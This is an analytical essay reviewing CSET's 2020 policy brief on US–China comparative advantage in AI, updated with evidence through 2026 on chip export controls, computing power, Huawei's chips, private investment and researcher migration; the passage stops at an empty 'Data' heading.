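# CSET's 2020 policy brief "The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence"

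## What the brief asked and how it compared the two countries

In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Imbrie, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai compared the United States and China as developers of AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the policy brief in January 2020. It opens with three questions: who is leading in AI, how to measure leadership, and which kinds of advantage matter most strategically.

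CSET, which dates its founding to early 2019, was then about a year old. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded it with $55 million over five years and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In Georgetown University's announcement of the centre, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said CSET would focus on AI because demand for policy analysis of it had grown much faster than supply.

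The three authors had backgrounds in foreign policy and the study of China. Imbrie was a senior fellow at CSET and, according to CSET's profile *Andrew Imbrie*, had been a speechwriter and policy planner for Secretary of State John Kerry from 2013 to 2017. He also advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Kania was a research fellow working on Chinese military innovation and a doctoral student in government at Harvard, according to CSET's profile *Elsa Kania*. Laskai was a visiting researcher who had worked at the Council on Foreign Relations and, according to CSET's profile *Lorand Laskai*, at the research arm of the Financial Times in Beijing.

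Two government documents formed the background to the question. One was a three-step plan for AI that China's State Council issued in July 2017, which Kania helped translate into English for DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for Chinese AI to match advanced levels elsewhere by 2020, for some of it to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow to 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan by those years. The State Council also said fairly bluntly that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top specialists.

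The American document followed in February 2019. In the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), President Donald Trump declared that the United States already led the world in AI research and deployment, and set up an American AI Initiative to maintain that lead. The order contains no measurements to support the claim. Imbrie and colleagues cite it alongside the earlier Chinese document, which set a date for taking the lead, and argue that such ambitions deserve serious attention, but only when checked against where each country stands.

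### Twelve dimensions and a verdict

The comparison covers twelve dimensions in four groups. The brief's introduction summarizes each of the first ten. The last two, norms and military power, appear only in the body, so their entries here condense a longer discussion.

| Group | Dimension | Position in January 2020, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Core elements | 1. Chips and hardware | US strength in the near term, Chinese challenge in the long term |
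| | 2. Data | No general advantage; it depends on the sector and the application |
| | 3. Research and algorithms | The field is open, so a durable advantage is unlikely for either |
| Enablers | 4. AI workforce | US strong, above all at the top; China training people at a faster-growing pace |
| | 5. Funding for research | US slow to add money; China catching up |
| | 6. Commercial investment and applications | US venture capital larger; Chinese start-ups raise as much or more |
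| Systemic drivers | 7. Economy and innovation ecosystem | Long-standing US strength; China overcoming old weaknesses |
| | 8. Education and universities | US universities strong, schools weak; Chinese universities uneven but rising |
| | 9. Immigration of skilled people | US advantage, in danger from restrictive policy; China may struggle to attract immigrants |
| | 10. Research networks | US better placed when it works with allies; China becoming more central |
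| Geopolitical influence | 11. Norms, standards and governance | US has a postwar inheritance that it is neglecting; China is investing in influence |
| | 12. Defence and military power | US technologically superior; China modernising faster than expected |

For each dimension, the brief describes American strengths and weaknesses and then Chinese ones. It doesn't score or weight the dimensions or combine them into an overall result. Nearly all the evidence is second-hand, drawn from market reports, university rankings, patent and citation counts, Chinese ministry notices and newspaper stories. The first-hand evidence includes a comparison of user numbers at the most valuable American and Chinese technology companies, and a remark by the founder of a Chinese AI start-up, who complained to one of the brief's authors of "too much money chasing too few good ideas".

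In national defence, for example, Imbrie and colleagues credit the United States with superiority in 14 categories of military systems, from nuclear attack submarines to satellites, as well as a worldwide array of sensors and long experience with weapons that can take 15 to 20 years to build. The American weaknesses they list are slow procurement, outdated software and an uneasy relationship between the Pentagon and the companies and universities that do the best AI work. They list China's strengths as rapid modernisation, a national strategy of "military-civil fusion" meant to give the armed forces access to commercial technology, and research on drone swarms and AI-assisted command. The Chinese weaknesses they list are a lack of recent combat experience and trouble with technologies such as high-performance aircraft engines.

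The items in the two lists can't be compared directly. A submarine is not an AI capability, and the drone control system that a Chinese exhibitor displayed at the 2018 Zhuhai air show is little evidence of what Chinese units could field. The brief acknowledges part of this problem, noting that most measures of military spending and strength miss the way China invests against particular American advantages. On the economy, it also acknowledges having no good evidence that American markets are more competitive than Chinese ones. For many of its twelve dimensions, the brief gives useful information about both countries but no common measure for comparing them.

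The overall verdict is that neither country has a "clear or uncontested advantage" in AI, and that it is too early to tell who leads in the long run. Taken together, though, the ten summaries somewhat favor the United States. China is not ahead outright in any of them, although it comes closest in commercial investment. Neither country leads in data or algorithms. In most of the other areas, the United States holds the better position and China is gaining on it. The verdict therefore depends a good deal on the word "clear", and it reflects the direction of change as much as the two countries' positions in 2020.

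Based on their comparison of the two countries, Imbrie and colleagues recommend that the United States raise total research and development spending to at least three percent of GDP, fund risky AI research over the long term with a focus on safety and testing, support chip research, and explore building essential foundries at home. They also recommend improving science teaching, offering more visas and permanent residence to skilled foreigners while better screening out the few bad actors, and working with allies on research and rules for AI.

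### Two meanings of comparative advantage

"The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence" mostly uses "comparative advantage" in a different sense from its exact meaning in economics. In the classical theory, which David Ricardo worked out in 1817, a country has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other things to make that product than another country does, meaning that its opportunity cost is lower. Economists use a separate term, absolute advantage, for being better at making the product.

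Suppose that two countries each make only chip designs and AI applications, and that a year of one worker's time yields the following:

| | Designs per worker-year | Applications per worker-year | Cost of one application | Cost of one design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 10 | 1 design | 1 application |
| Country B | 2 | 8 | 0.25 of a design | 4 applications |

Country A is better at making both designs and applications. But a worker in A gives up a whole design to make one application, while a worker in B gives up only a quarter of a design. B therefore has the comparative advantage in applications, and A has it in designs.

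If A moves one worker from applications to designs, it gains 10 designs and loses 10 applications. If B moves two workers from designs to applications, it loses 4 designs and gains 16 applications. Together they now make 6 more designs and 6 more applications with the same number of workers. If they then trade at, say, half a design per application, both benefit. A gives up half a design for each application it gets from B, instead of the whole design it would give up to make one itself. B receives half a design for each application it trades and gives up only a quarter of a design to make it.

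It follows that a country can fall behind in every industry and still have a comparative advantage, which people outside economics often miss. Krugman (1996), in *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, told a sceptical acquaintance, "You always have a comparative advantage in something." Krugman complained that politicians and popular writers take the term to mean competitive advantage and picture countries as rival companies, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. In the theory, trade normally raises real incomes in both countries. Krugman (1996), in *Ricardo’s difficult idea*, found it hard to get otherwise well-read people to understand this implication.

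Imbrie and colleagues never define "comparative advantage", and their comparisons don't consider opportunity cost. They write that the United States has a comparative advantage in developing and fielding advanced weapons, that its allies give it comparative advantages in deterring adversaries, and that companies with users in many countries may have one because their data are more diverse. In each case they could have written "relative strength" without changing the meaning. Their main question, who has the comparative advantage in AI, therefore means who is stronger at it.

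If comparative advantage is meant in Ricardo's sense, the natural advice would be to specialise in what the country gives up least to make and buy the rest from abroad. The brief recommends reinforcing strengths and repairing weaknesses at the same time, which makes sense if the worry is falling behind but is close to meaningless as advice about comparative advantage. Ricardo's concept also allows for the possibility that China could improve at AI applications and Americans could be better off as a result. Treating advantage as relative strength obscures that possibility, because any Chinese improvement then narrows an American lead by definition.

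The Ricardian argument, however, assumes that the other country will go on selling. A government that fears losing its supply of chips in a crisis has a reason to care about what it can make itself, whatever the opportunity cost, and a national security think tank is entitled to take that government's point of view. Another branch of trade theory also suits the brief better than Ricardo's. Krugman describes industries with large economies of scale, or with know-how that spills over between neighbouring firms, in which an early start can keep production in one place for a long time. He names Silicon Valley as the standard example. Imbrie and colleagues make a similar point when they write that American advantages took decades to build and are hard to buy or copy, although Krugman doubted that governments could gain much by acting on the theory. Still, the brief uses "comparative advantage"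 more loosely than Ricardo did, so it can't rely on the authority of his theory, and "relative strengths", which also appears in the brief, would have been the better title.

### The missing weights

An unweighted list of dimensions doesn't show which country leads. Suppose, using invented scores out of ten, that the United States gets 8 for chips and 5 for applications, while China gets 4 and 8. With equal weights, the United States leads 6.5 to 6. With the same scores but 70 percent of the weight on applications, China leads 6.8 to 5.9. Twelve dimensions leave far more room to choose weights that produce a preferred answer. If no weights are given, readers have to supply their own, and they will probably do so without noticing.

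Counting headings does not solve this problem, because the choice of headings already gives some factors more weight than others. Three of the twelve (workforce, education and immigration) concern the supply of skilled people, and only one concerns chips. A simple tally therefore gives talent three times the weight of chips, and I doubt that many readers would defend that ratio.

Adding up the dimensions may be the wrong way to compare the two countries. If nobody can train a large model without advanced chips, a country short of chips cannot make up for it with extra data, and its weakest dimension matters more than its average.

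The choice of headings is a judgement too. The brief acknowledges a debt to an earlier list in *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that Kania co-wrote. That report lists six possible elements of national power in AI, also without weights: data, talent, computing resources, organisations able to adopt the technology, cooperation between government and companies, and the willingness to act. The last three have no heading of their own among the brief's twelve, while education, immigration and research networks do. A country that invents little but puts AI to use quickly would look better on the older list.

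Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that no single formula can determine who is winning or will lead in the long term. They add in an endnote that they are offering a framework for assessing the evidence and do not claim to be comprehensive. They argue that AI covers too many techniques and uses for one measure to capture, that specialists still disagree about which data track progress, and that the field moves so fast that an asset such as a large store of data may lose its value.

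This is a convincing argument against producing a single index number, because any such number in January 2020 would mostly have recorded its makers' guesses about which inputs would matter. It is a weaker argument against ranking the dimensions at all, because the brief's third opening question was which advantages have the greatest strategic importance. The brief partly answers that question by calling hardware, data and algorithms the building blocks of AI and stressing American prominence in hardware, talent and basic research. Its conclusions leave the rest to American policymakers, who are to identify which elements of leadership are vital. The brief describes the problems of hardware and talent well, but it doesn't help a policymaker with a limited budget choose between a chip foundry and a scholarship programme.

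## Chips, computing power and investment

Imbrie and colleagues first cite market shares as evidence of American strength in chips. In 2018 US companies made nearly half of the world's $469 billion in chip sales. Almost all makers of chipmaking equipment were American, Dutch or Japanese, and firms based in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea manufactured nearly all high-end AI chips. A Chinese chipmaker that lost these suppliers could not replace them. Imbrie and colleagues call such steps in the supply chain chokepoints and give the example of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips. US sanctions in October 2018 deprived it of equipment and virtually halted production.

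The sales figure adds little to this argument, because leverage depends on whether buyers can get similar chips elsewhere. Even a small supplier can have a great deal of leverage if it has no rivals. Imbrie and colleagues address this more directly when they write that China had usually found a workaround quickly if the United States acted alone and substitutes existed. China would have more trouble with technologies that have no comparable substitute.

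"The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence" also describes American control over chips as weakening. Many US chip companies only design chips and pay a foundry, most often Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. TSMC also made chips for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, so Huawei could compete with American designers and get round US export controls. Washington could require a licence for foreign-made goods only if they had at least 25 percent American content, and the Commerce Department was considering lowering that threshold to 10 percent.

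The brief warns of two risks in using chokepoints. Controls would hurt US companies that depend on Chinese revenue, and overusing them could drive those companies abroad or help their foreign competitors. Controls could also spur China to make its own chips, which it had become more determined to do since the United States put the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE on a trade blacklist.

China reportedly planned to invest over $100 billion in chips within a decade, but Imbrie and colleagues doubted that resolve would be enough. They thought state subsidies suited the chip industry badly because it moves fast and demands both business sense and deep technical skill. Nearly 20 years of Chinese effort had produced no close rival to the x86 processors that run most personal computers. SMIC, China's most successful foundry, had limited government involvement in its early years. However, they expected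 catching up to become easier as progress in shrinking transistors slowed. Chinese AI chips had so far succeeded mainly at inference (running a finished model). Training still relied on Nvidia's chips, and they left open whether Huawei could compete in that area.

### Export controls from 2020 to 2026

In May 2020, four months after the brief appeared, the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, regardless of how much American content the chips had. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2022, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further and restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

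BIS has revised these controls repeatedly. In November 2023 it added more types of equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Another rule from that month requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

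On January 15, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers and third-party testing in the United States. In May, however, BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig.

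The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with remote access to chips. Previously, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Computing power is significant if its total processing performance (a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) is above 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

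The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that dealers there will divert them. US-owned buyers are exempt. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI points to a sign of such diversion in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

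The United States needed its allies' help to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips. An endnote in the brief cites a January 2020 Reuters report that American officials had pressed the Dutch government hard to stop a sale to China. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV.

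These controls have worked roughly as one would expect from the brief's remark on substitutes. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow and costly. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. It doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. TSMC also plans two further generations by 2029, so progress in shrinking transistors has not slowed enough to help China.

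### Who has the computing power

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5 to 15 percent, depending on what they count.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute delivered in the first half of 2026 | 78% | not given |
| AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | not given | just over 5% |
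| Performance of known chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

All four rows use Epoch's data. The first is based on customs records and estimates of China's domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same work, gives the 78 percent figure and puts China's share of the world's AI chips by number at about 18 percent. The gap between 18 and 10 percent reflects how much weaker the average chip in China is.

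The ownership estimate looks low partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute in China. Including these chips would raise the Chinese share from just over 5 percent to nearly 8 percent. The cluster figures are the least reliable of the four because they cover only a fraction of the world's clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same kind of data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so none of these estimates measures how much compute they can use.

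Even with generous allowances, the American lead is several-fold, and the United States took a larger share in early 2026 than over the whole period since 2022. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

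The United States still depends on Taiwan for AI chips. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although its US expansion began operating in 2025. Imbrie and colleagues were right to worry about this dependence and to suggest building essential foundries in the United States. But Epoch estimates that shocks to the chip supply would hit China 2.7 times as hard as the United States.

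### Can Huawei rival Nvidia?

Huawei's expected output answers much of the question the brief left open. Epoch expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The Ascend chips are also much weaker, and even the best, the Ascend 950, has only about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100. In total computing power, Huawei's output for the year would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6 percent.

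Memory is the tightest constraint, and the brief doesn't discuss it as a chokepoint for AI. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's production shows how much depends on it:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, which Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
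| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Epoch expects Fujian Jinhua (JHICC), whose production the 2018 sanctions stopped, to be one of the firms making significant amounts of HBM by 2030. The brief's best example of a chokepoint therefore also shows that the effects of closing one can fade over a decade if a government is willing to pay.

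The record on subsidies is mixed too. China's state-backed chip industry has progressed further than the sceptics in the brief expected, with a working supply of AI chips and the beginnings of its own high-bandwidth memory, but China is not self-sufficient. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch projects that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

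Huawei has made progress in chips for training AI models but is not yet a full rival to Nvidia. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Since then Meituan, best known for food delivery, has reported training a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to power training.

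Chinese developers can therefore train large models on Chinese hardware, but doing so takes extra time and effort. Epoch AI attributes this to buggy, unstable and poorly documented software, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for some years whenever they can get them.

### Whether the controls worked or backfired

The case for the controls rests on quantity. China has too few advanced chips, can't make enough of its own, and has to smuggle many of the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei raised production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That seems exaggerated, since Epoch puts the gap in 2026 at about 26-fold, but both agree that Huawei cannot close it soon. The Council also warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the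 same arithmetic speed as an H100, so on Epoch's figures those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

Some of the gap would exist without controls, because American companies have spent far more on AI. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling is better evidence than the gap that the controls limit Chinese buyers' access to chips, because they would be unlikely to take on the cost and legal risk of smuggling hundreds of thousands of chips if they could easily buy what they needed.

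The first argument that the controls backfire is that Nvidia has lost customers in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that analysts expect Chinese chips to meet 90 percent of domestic demand. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu of Huawei says that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei concedes that statistics on Nvidia's share are hard to gather.

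Huawei outsells Nvidia in China, but Nvidia can barely enter that market, so the sales don't show that the two companies are equals. Nvidia's loss of Chinese customers may still matter in the long run, because software improves when demanding users find its faults. Chinese developers once had little reason to put up with Huawei's software, but chip scarcity now pushes them to use it, and the problems they report help Huawei improve the next version. Epoch considers this feedback a credible route to better performance, though still in its early stages. SemiAnalysis adds that Chinese companies have learned to get more work out of the chips they have.

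It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China's 2017 AI plan and the investment described in the brief show that it wanted its own chips well before October 2022. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia, more than they changed the government's aims.

The brief's warning about foreign competitors has come true inside China but barely outside it. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it can't meet demand in China and so has little to export. The warning that American firms would move abroad has less support. The brief's example is a chip-technology group that was moving to Switzerland in 2019, and relocating is now a less effective way to avoid US rules because they apply to American chips wherever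 they are sent.

Imbrie and colleagues did not consider that China might use its own chokepoints against the United States in return. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume some sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials.

On the evidence up to December 2026, the controls have limited the computing power China can get, as intended. The drawback is that they strengthen China's chip industry, an effect that would mostly be felt in the 2030s. How to weigh the two depends mainly on when computing power matters most. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within a few years has good reason to accept the drawback, and much more reason than someone who expects decades of gradual competition. The brief was right to recommend that policymakers balance near-term leverage against long-term damage,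 but it did not explain how to do so.

### Money for AI companies

Imbrie and colleagues also wrote that Chinese AI start-ups attracted funding comparable to or above that of American ones. They say that Chinese funding "more than doubled", from $7.3 billion in 2017 to $55.8 billion in 2018, but the 2018 figure is more than seven and a half times the 2017 figure. If funding had only slightly more than doubled, the 2017 figure would have been about $25 billion.

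The figures probably measure different things. The 2018 figure comes from a Chinese research institute and covers "total financing for AI" at 577 companies, or almost $97 million per company, which is a lot for start-ups. The brief gives no source for the $7.3 billion, and the attached endnote contains only the founder's complaint about too much money. The claim that China received 48 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017 comes from a separate report by the market research firm CB Insights.

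That share supports rough parity, or a Chinese lead, for 2017. The evidence for later years is weaker. US start-ups raised $9.3 billion in venture capital in 2018, a sixth of the Chinese total, but the two figures probably aren't comparable. In 2019, American AI start-ups had raised $6.6 billion by September, and those in all other countries combined had raised $6.7 billion. China could have matched the United States only if its start-ups had received nearly all of that $6.7 billion.

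By 2025 the United States and China were far from parity in private AI investment. The US total that year was $285.9 billion and China's was $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to AI Index 2026 figures on the dashboard *US vs China*.

These figures cover only private money, so they leave out Chinese state funds. The brief estimated government guidance funds, which invest public money alongside private capital, at tens of billions of dollars. Even if these funds had put $50 billion into AI in 2025 alone, a very large sum for one year, the American total would still be more than four and a half times the Chinese one. Leaving out state money makes the ratio of 23 to 1 misleading, but that money would have to exceed $270 billion a year for the two totals to be equal.

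Private investment in this sense also excludes what established companies spend on their own equipment. Huawei's Horinger data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than half of China's recorded private AI investment for 2025. Counting such projects would raise the Chinese total considerably, but it would raise the American total by far more, because the five largest US owners hold so much of the world's compute. Chinese AI companies also have less income to invest. Epoch estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

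## Researchers, data and algorithms

The brief counts AI researchers among the main American strengths. Its figures come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which estimated that 28,536 people worked in AI in the United States at the end of 2017 and 18,232 in China. The United States had 5,518 "top" researchers, about 19 percent of its total, while China had 977, about 5 percent, and ranked eighth in the world in number of top researchers. The United States therefore led by 1.6 to 1 overall and by 5.6 to 1 among top researchers.

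The 5.6-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Tsinghua identified top researchers by their h-index. Someone with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Collecting that many citations takes years, so the measure favours countries where the field is well established. Part of the American lead was likely to shrink as young Chinese researchers grew older and their papers gathered citations.

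Reporting on the Tsinghua study in 2018, Deng put the American share of the world's AI workers at 13.9 percent and the Chinese share at 8.9 percent. More than three-quarters of the workers were in other countries, which matters a great deal to a country that recruits abroad.

Imbrie and colleagues thought immigration decisive because the United States already depended on it. Most of the country's computer scientists and electrical engineers were foreign-born, as were more than two-thirds of its graduate students in those subjects. The number of American graduate students in AI had hardly grown since the early 1990s. China was expanding its training fast, and 196 of its universities had introduced a degree in big data and data science by mid-2019. The United States could keep up only by attracting people from abroad, many of them from China itself. Each Chinese graduate who settles in the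 United States adds one researcher to the American total and removes one from the Chinese total.

### Where leading researchers work now

The best recent evidence on this is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment's China centre published in September 2026. It continues the think tank MacroPolo's count of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2025 conference had 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and Carnegie used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of those authors. It defines a researcher's origin as the country where they earned their undergraduate degree, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American.

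| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With an undergraduate degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China's share of these researchers rose because it trained more of them and kept more of those it trained. Between 2022 and 2025, the proportion it kept rose from 57 to 69 percent, and researchers who trained and stayed in China went from 26 to 39 percent of all authors. The two causes mattered about equally, since either one alone would have raised the figure to about 32 percent. Researchers trained elsewhere account for the rest of China's 41 percent in 2025.

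The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more Chinese graduates are staying in China because its AI industry has more jobs for them and because tighter US visa rules make it harder to leave. CSET had warned about the visa rules in its brief. The data can't show how much each factor contributed, but China's booming AI industry would have kept more graduates at home even if US visa policy had been generous.

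The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. These numbers match the difference between where people work and where they took their first degree. Of the just over 10,000 authors sampled, 34 percent work in the United States but only 13 percent studied there as undergraduates, and that 21-point difference is roughly 2,100 people. The numbers therefore don't count moves made during 2025, and some of these people will have moved decades ago.

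The same figures show how much the United States still depends on immigrants. It keeps 89 percent of the authors it trains, so Americans by this definition fill only about a third of the places in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) likewise described American strength in AI as enduring and built on Chinese talent. For every US-trained author working in China, 30 Chinese-trained authors work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

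### Is the United States still attracting people?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* seems to contradict Carnegie twice. It reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, and that the number of researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year.

The first contradiction arises because the data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent outside China. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, far more than in India (50,460) or Germany (48,520), but its data can't show whether the United States is ahead of China. Another data company, Digital Science, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The American lead of 1.6 to 1 in the Tsinghua figures has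 probably disappeared, though the definitions differ too much to measure the change.

Also, the chart behind the 89 percent figure shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, rather than arrivals alone. If 1,000 people arrive and 760 leave in one year, and 1,000 arrive and 974 leave in a later year, the net flow falls from 240 to 26, or by 89 percent, with no change in arrivals. The actual American net flow fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, both as 12-month averages. Fewer people may be coming, more may be leaving, or both.

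The two studies are compatible because Carnegie's figures reflect whole careers, while the AI Index tracks recent moves in a much wider group. The United States can therefore still have many foreign researchers while adding very few new ones. If the recent trend continues, it will show up in Carnegie's figures only gradually, as people retire or go home.

NeurIPS chooses its papers in much the same way each year, so its author counts are useful for tracking change over time. They are less useful for judging who is building the strongest models, because many company researchers no longer publish. Stanford HAI finds that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and only six of those of 2024, yet made over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that disclose least, so the NeurIPS count probably understates the American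 position. Peking University has replaced Google as the institution with the most authors, perhaps partly because Google has become more secretive.

Carnegie's comparison of NeurIPS authors to Navy SEALs overstates how select they are. There are 25,677 of them, more than Tsinghua's estimate of the entire Chinese AI workforce in 2017. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, so noise could explain a point or two of the change, but the shift of 12 to 14 points is too large to be only noise.

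The brief's advice on visas has become more urgent but is less likely to be enough. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), which traced the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers, also urged Washington to compete harder to attract and retain researchers. But China now trains more than half of the authors at NeurIPS, and it will have many good researchers even if the United States keeps recruiting some of the best.

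### The forecast about citations

Imbrie and colleagues quoted a forecast from the Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025. The institute looked at the top tiers separately because a country's average can rise when it publishes more middling papers or fewer bad ones, even if it produces no more outstanding work.

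Current data allow only a rough check, since Stanford HAI covers English-language papers up to 2024 and has no series for the top 1 percent. It does have figures on either side of that level:

| AI papers of 2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of all citations | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers in the 100 most cited | 46 | 41 |

China is well ahead of the United States in total citations but slightly behind in its share of the 100 most-cited papers. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. A hundred papers out of some 258,000 is the top 0.04 percent, a much stricter standard than the top 1 percent, which is about 2,600 papers. China has probably matched or passed the United States in the top 1 percent, which makes the forecast roughly right. The average American paper still gets about one and a half times as many citations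 as the average Chinese one.

The United States leads in the top 100, but the AI Index counts Hong Kong's 15 papers separately from China's. If six of those had no author from the mainland, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead. The database also has no country for 39 percent of all papers, so none of these shares is exact.

Chinese research looks less impressive when judged by patent citations, and the brief was right that simple patent counts are unreliable. China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12 percent. But American patents receive 52 percent of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, and Chinese patents receive 30 percent. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

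### Data

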